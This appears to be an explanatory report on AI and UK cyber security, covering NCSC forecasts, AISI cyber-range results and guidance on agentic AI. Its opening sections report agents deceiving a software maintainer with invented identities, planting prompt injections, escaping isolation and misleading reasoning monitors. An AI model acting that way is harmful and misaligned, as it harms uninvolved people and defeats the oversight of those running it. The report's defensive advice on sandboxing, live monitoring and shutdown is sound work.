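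The British government also had an incident, during a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to sneak malicious code into open-source software and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also planted prompt injections for other AI systems to find. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' safety filters, and it found no resulting harm.

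The NCSC responded on 4 August. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said models had carried out unsanctioned actions and, in some cases, shown "human-like deceptive behaviour", as the UK Defence Journal reported. He called for "strong safeguards, real-time oversight, and clear plans" from the outset, and said detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. He did not discuss individual cases, but UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* linked his remarks to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

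The agent's actions can be called deceptive because it invented identities, but AISI could not say when, or how far, it understood that those actions were real. Anthropic at first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. On 9 September, Anthropic (2026) revised this view after finding that its models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

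### Guidance on agents and limits that help in both cases

The agencies had anticipated some of this in May. They warned that an agent with the goal of keeping a computer running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. They advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to assume that they may behave unexpectedly. They also said that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The NCSC summarised this advice in its own post, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* and New Business reprinted. The post says an agent is not ready for deployment if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

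On 20 August the NCSC followed this with interim advice for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy. It was still preparing formal guidance to replace the advice, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). The NCSC advised organisations to first decide how much autonomy an agent needs and what it must never do, and not to rely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards to enforce those limits.

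The privilege rule and CaMeL are less useful against a model that oversteps on its own, because both are meant to limit what text from outsiders can do. In the summer's tests, the task came from people entitled to set it. Under CaMeL, the planning model could put a harmful step in its own program, and the software would run it unless another control stopped it.

Limiting what an agent can reach helps in both cases because the limits work regardless of why it misbehaves. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if its test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The NCSC recommends blocking network connections by default and running agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, preferably with short-lived credentials. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim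 Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a four-level scale for network access, from no restrictions to a locally hosted model with no outside connection.

Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. The NCSC therefore recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that they work.

Monitoring also helps in both cases if it is fast enough. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test.

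Monitors should not depend too much on a model's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors that read models' written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour.

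The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to stop an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the underlying model as well as ending the program. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are around to intervene, before letting agents run overnight or over a weekend.

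## What the NCSC expects AI to do for attackers and defenders

The NCSC has also tried to forecast what it calls "uplift", meaning how much AI will add to what attackers can already do. A chatbot that drafts fluent emails gives a lot of uplift to a fraudster who writes poor English, but less to a spy agency with good linguists.

For the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, analysts estimated uplift over the following two years. They sorted attackers into three classes:

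- highly capable states
- other capable states, companies that sell hacking tools to states, and organised criminals
- less skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, who hack for a cause

The analysts rated each class on five tasks: scouting a target, tricking people, making tools such as malware, moving between computers on a network (lateral movement), and taking data out.

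The NCSC expected the least skilled attackers to gain more than others from using AI to trick people, with "significant uplift (from low base)". For malware and other tools, it expected "minimal uplift" for organised criminals and a "realistic possibility of uplift" for the most capable states. Lateral movement got the lowest ratings, with minimal uplift for the two more skilled groups and none for the least skilled.

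The grades are confusing. Plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift", and "realistic possibility of uplift" is a probability, so it doesn't show how much a capable state might gain.

The analysts thought that good training data would be the main limit on advanced uses. They wrote that a model could produce malware that evades security filters, but only if somebody trained it on good examples of exploits, the code that takes advantage of vulnerabilities. They also assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. The NCSC wanted to keep this assumption under review, because a breakthrough could change how attackers develop malware and find zero-days. But the definition is so vague that nobody could tell when the assumption had failed. A series of better models can also change the threat as much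 as a breakthrough would, with no clear date for the change.

### How the forecasts changed

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, shifted the emphasis from phishing to vulnerabilities. The NCSC judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find flaws and write exploits for them. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extended the forecasts to 2028, and its *Annual Review 2026*, published on 3 November, added more for the same period.

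| Date | Judgement | NCSC's phrase |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain |
| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely |
| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility |
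| May 2025 | A divide will open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that do not | Almost certain |
| June 2026 | Attackers will use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028 | Highly likely |
| November 2026 | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely |

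The ransomware forecast is compatible with the 2025 judgement on full automation, because a criminal gang could use AI-powered malware and still run the attack by hand. "AI-powered malware" could mean malware that a model wrote or malware that consults a model while it runs, and the forecast is much easier to fulfil if the first meaning counts. The headline of the NCSC's news release, *Cyber chief*, omitted the forecast's probability and described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

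Reports differ on the forecast Richard Horne gave in a June lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, attackers "will likely" exploit the old technology "at scale". But ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quoted Horne as saying "highly likely", with no mention of scale. The government repeated "highly likely" in a parliamentary answer on 8 July, according to EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026). RUSI's wording lowers the chance from 80–90% to 55–75% on the probability yardstick. It also describes a much bigger event, since a single attack would fulfil Horne's version.

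The 2025 assessment leaves out influence operations, such as attempts to sway voters. The NCSC had warned in its *Annual Review 2023* that people would almost certainly use language models to fabricate content around the next general election. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute later found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably affected the 2024 result.

### What AI models did to AISI's simulated networks

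AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, in consultation with the NCSC. It models the network of a fictional firm that produces sensitive commercial research and follows many good security practices. AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, failed every time. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to KBY Technologies. The median cost was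 $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

A real company would be harder to attack in some ways. Zero Energy had no security team to notice the intrusion, no cloud systems and no real users, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login credentials. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse such work.

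These safeguards will matter less once people can download similar models, because users can often remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. AISI estimates that open models trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027.

The NCSC responded on 1 December with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British corporate networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or its more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It also warned that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

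The results are hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgement on automation. The NCSC had called the *development* of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, and 19 months later two models could carry one out in a simulation. The judgement may still hold if it was about attacks on real victims who are defending themselves. "Unlikely" also left a chance of 25–35%, so one such attack would not prove the analysts wrong. However, even allowing for the easier conditions of a simulation, they were too confident when they added, without a hedge, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

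### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 22 June 2026 Horne and the heads of five other cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries warned that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They urged leaders to expose fewer systems, patch faster, replace unsupported technology, tighten access and rehearse for incidents, and admitted that none of this advice was new. Their warning is hard to test because they gave no probability and did not explain what would count as a transformation.

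By late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents.

The attackers use agentic frameworks, software that lets a language model plan and run an attack by operating hacking tools. They combine these frameworks with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Developers originally built the frameworks for red teaming. The NCSC named six of them and said Artex was getting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used Artex in October to compromise the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups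 use it.

The old weaknesses that attackers exploit include forgotten keys and unprotected APIs. An AI agent can search for these exhaustively and learn from each failure immediately. A key that a company left exposed in 2023 might have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent may now find it in minutes. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

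The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. Defenders are more likely to notice a clumsy AI agent than a careful one, so the attacks they know about may be simpler than the ones they have missed. Not every known case involved old flaws. Google has disrupted a campaign that used a zero-day exploit developed with AI, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*.

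The NCSC's annual figures do not show how much AI has contributed. In the year to August 2025 it classed 204 of 429 incidents as nationally significant, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported 80 of 337 for the following year. A fall of more than half would be remarkable, and it does not fit Horne's statement in early 2026 that the NCSC was handling four such incidents a week. The NCSC may have changed how it grades incidents. In any case, the latest year ended on 31 August, just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

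### Which forecasts have held up

The NCSC correctly predicted that AI would mainly improve existing methods. In 2025, it also correctly predicted that criminals would repurpose AI security-testing tools and that finding vulnerabilities would become AI's most important use in hacking. At the launch of the 2026 review, Horne said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month.

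Automation came sooner than the NCSC expected. In 2024 its analysts forecast that AI would give attackers little or no uplift in lateral movement over the next two years, but three months after that period ended, a model completed an entire simulated attack on a company. They also expected advanced uses to remain limited to attackers with expertise and good data of their own, but by autumn 2026 attackers could get much of what they needed from a free framework and a cheap model. The analysts had, however, called it a "realistic possibility" that expertise and data would matter less once better models spread.

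The forecasts for 2028 can't be judged yet. Neither can the warning that critical systems could become more vulnerable, because the NCSC made it conditional on defences lagging and did not define how to measure the change. Horne told the RUSI audience that the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believed states were behind about 75% of them, according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). These figures are a good reason to worry about infrastructure, but they don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

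### The patch wave

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Mythos Preview reportedly helped to identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. But each vulnerability needs a fix, which every organisation using the software then has to install. Ollie Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes decades of technical debt. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, he advised them to start with internet-facing systems, automate updates where possible and plan for more frequent patching. Organisations may have to retire some old technology because nobody can secure it.

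A patch protects the organisations that install it but can endanger those that do not, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then look for anyone still running the old one. A bank that updates its systems automatically overnight would be safer after the patch, but a hospital with a scanner that runs on software its maker no longer supports would be easier to attack.

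The NCSC forecast this divide in 2025. It saw only a "remote chance" (at most 5%) that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, and so was almost certain that a large proportion of systems would fall behind. That was a safe prediction, because some organisations have always been much better protected than others. It is harder to tell whether AI is widening the gap, and the NCSC has not published a measure of it. Alan Woodward, a professor of cyber security at the University of Surrey, also told the Guardian that if defenders cannot get advanced tools to find their own flaws, "the bad guys will beat them to it".

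### Whether defenders keep the advantage

In the 2026 review, the NCSC argues that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" (reported in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Defenders own or run the system, so they can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour. For example, a company can create an administrator account that no employee uses. An AI agent that tries every account it finds will log in to this one too, and the company will know at once that it has an intruder. The NCSC adds that defenders will lose this advantage unless they invest and adopt AI in a disciplined way.

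The NCSC's Dave Chismon is more pessimistic about the near future. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, which suits automation. A defender's agent often has no such signal, because the absence of a breach may mean that it stopped an intruder or that nobody tried to get in. The defender's agent also acts on a live system, where a patch that takes down a company's remote access or a firewall rule that blocks its payments can do as much damage as an attack. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each risky action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence down.

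Both arguments start from the fact that defenders own the system. They can watch and change it, but they also suffer the consequences of every mistake, while an attacker can fail many times and lose almost nothing. The NCSC is optimistic about what defenders could do with enough preparation, whereas Chismon is warning about what they can safely automate today. On the evidence from autumn 2026, Chismon is right for now. The NCSC's longer-term claim is plausible for organisations that know what they own and keep it up to date, but many organisations do not.

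The history of earlier hacking tools gives some support to the view that the imbalance will be temporary. Aybars Tuncdogan, in RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, compares the new models to automated hacking tools such as Metasploit, which caused similar alarm in the 2000s. Attackers used those tools, but defenders also used them to test their own security. Tuncdogan expects the greatest danger in the period before defenders adapt. The comparison is imperfect, because Metasploit needed a person to operate it and improved far more slowly than current models do. AISI has estimated that the length of hacking task a model can reliably complete on its own doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, defenders may have to adapt to new models before they have finished adapting to the current ones.

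Britain would also depend on foreign companies for the best defensive tools. A supplier could raise its prices or restrict access, and it might see sensitive government code. Tuncdogan suggests using the leading commercial models for less sensitive work and models under British control for the rest.

Horne argues that, because the threat keeps changing, organisations should stop treating cyber security as a risk they can manage down to an acceptable level. In the June lecture he called it a "contest" in which the only benchmark that matters is how an organisation compares with its opponent. This approach fits the pace of AI better than an annual risk review does. But a small business has to decide how much to spend on security even though it cannot know how capable its opponents are. The first objective in the NCSC's own Cyber Assessment Framework is still called "managing security risk".

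### What the government has built so far

The NCSC's older guidance on "intelligent security tools" was for organisations choosing security products with AI built in. The government is now testing frontier models on its own networks. Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot, and officials then extended it to live government systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities". That is encouraging, but the figure would be more informative if the government also said how many of the issues were real, how many it had fixed and how many an ordinary scan would have found.

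Two larger projects will follow. The £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV) will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Cyber Shield, whose first phase will cost £60 million, will be a national network of AI agents. Security firms and open-source developers will write the agents that work inside organisations, and the NCSC will supply the platform and information about threats.

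The first phase of Cyber Shield will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. Chismon worries about actions like blocking, since an agent that blocks the wrong connection could cut off a hospital's laboratory. In his post, he advises organisations to judge such risks before they automate a task by considering how many systems an action could reach, how critical those systems are, how much harm the action could do, how predictable the result is and whether they can undo it. Summarising threat reports for an analyst carries little risk, so it is a good place to start. The NCSC is preparing a research agenda on the harder cases.

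A critic quoted by SecurityBrief UK doubted that agents could repair networks whose owners "can't run a basic patch cycle". The National Audit Office had found that nearly a third of government IT was legacy technology, and that half of the vulnerable systems had no fully funded plan to repair them. Routers and switches that link office networks to industrial equipment often go unpatched because neither the office team nor the industrial team thinks it owns them. An agent cannot fix a device that nobody has told it about. Agents could help find such devices, which is part of the case for NERV, but replacing them would still require funding.

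For the same reason, most organisations should not rush to hunt for new bugs with AI. In the 2026 review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with one of four familiar methods: exploiting a public-facing application, exploiting a remote service, phishing or misusing valid accounts. A company with a backlog of known flaws gains little from finding more. Chismon advises organisations to keep improving security "the traditional way" rather than wait for AI agents to do it.
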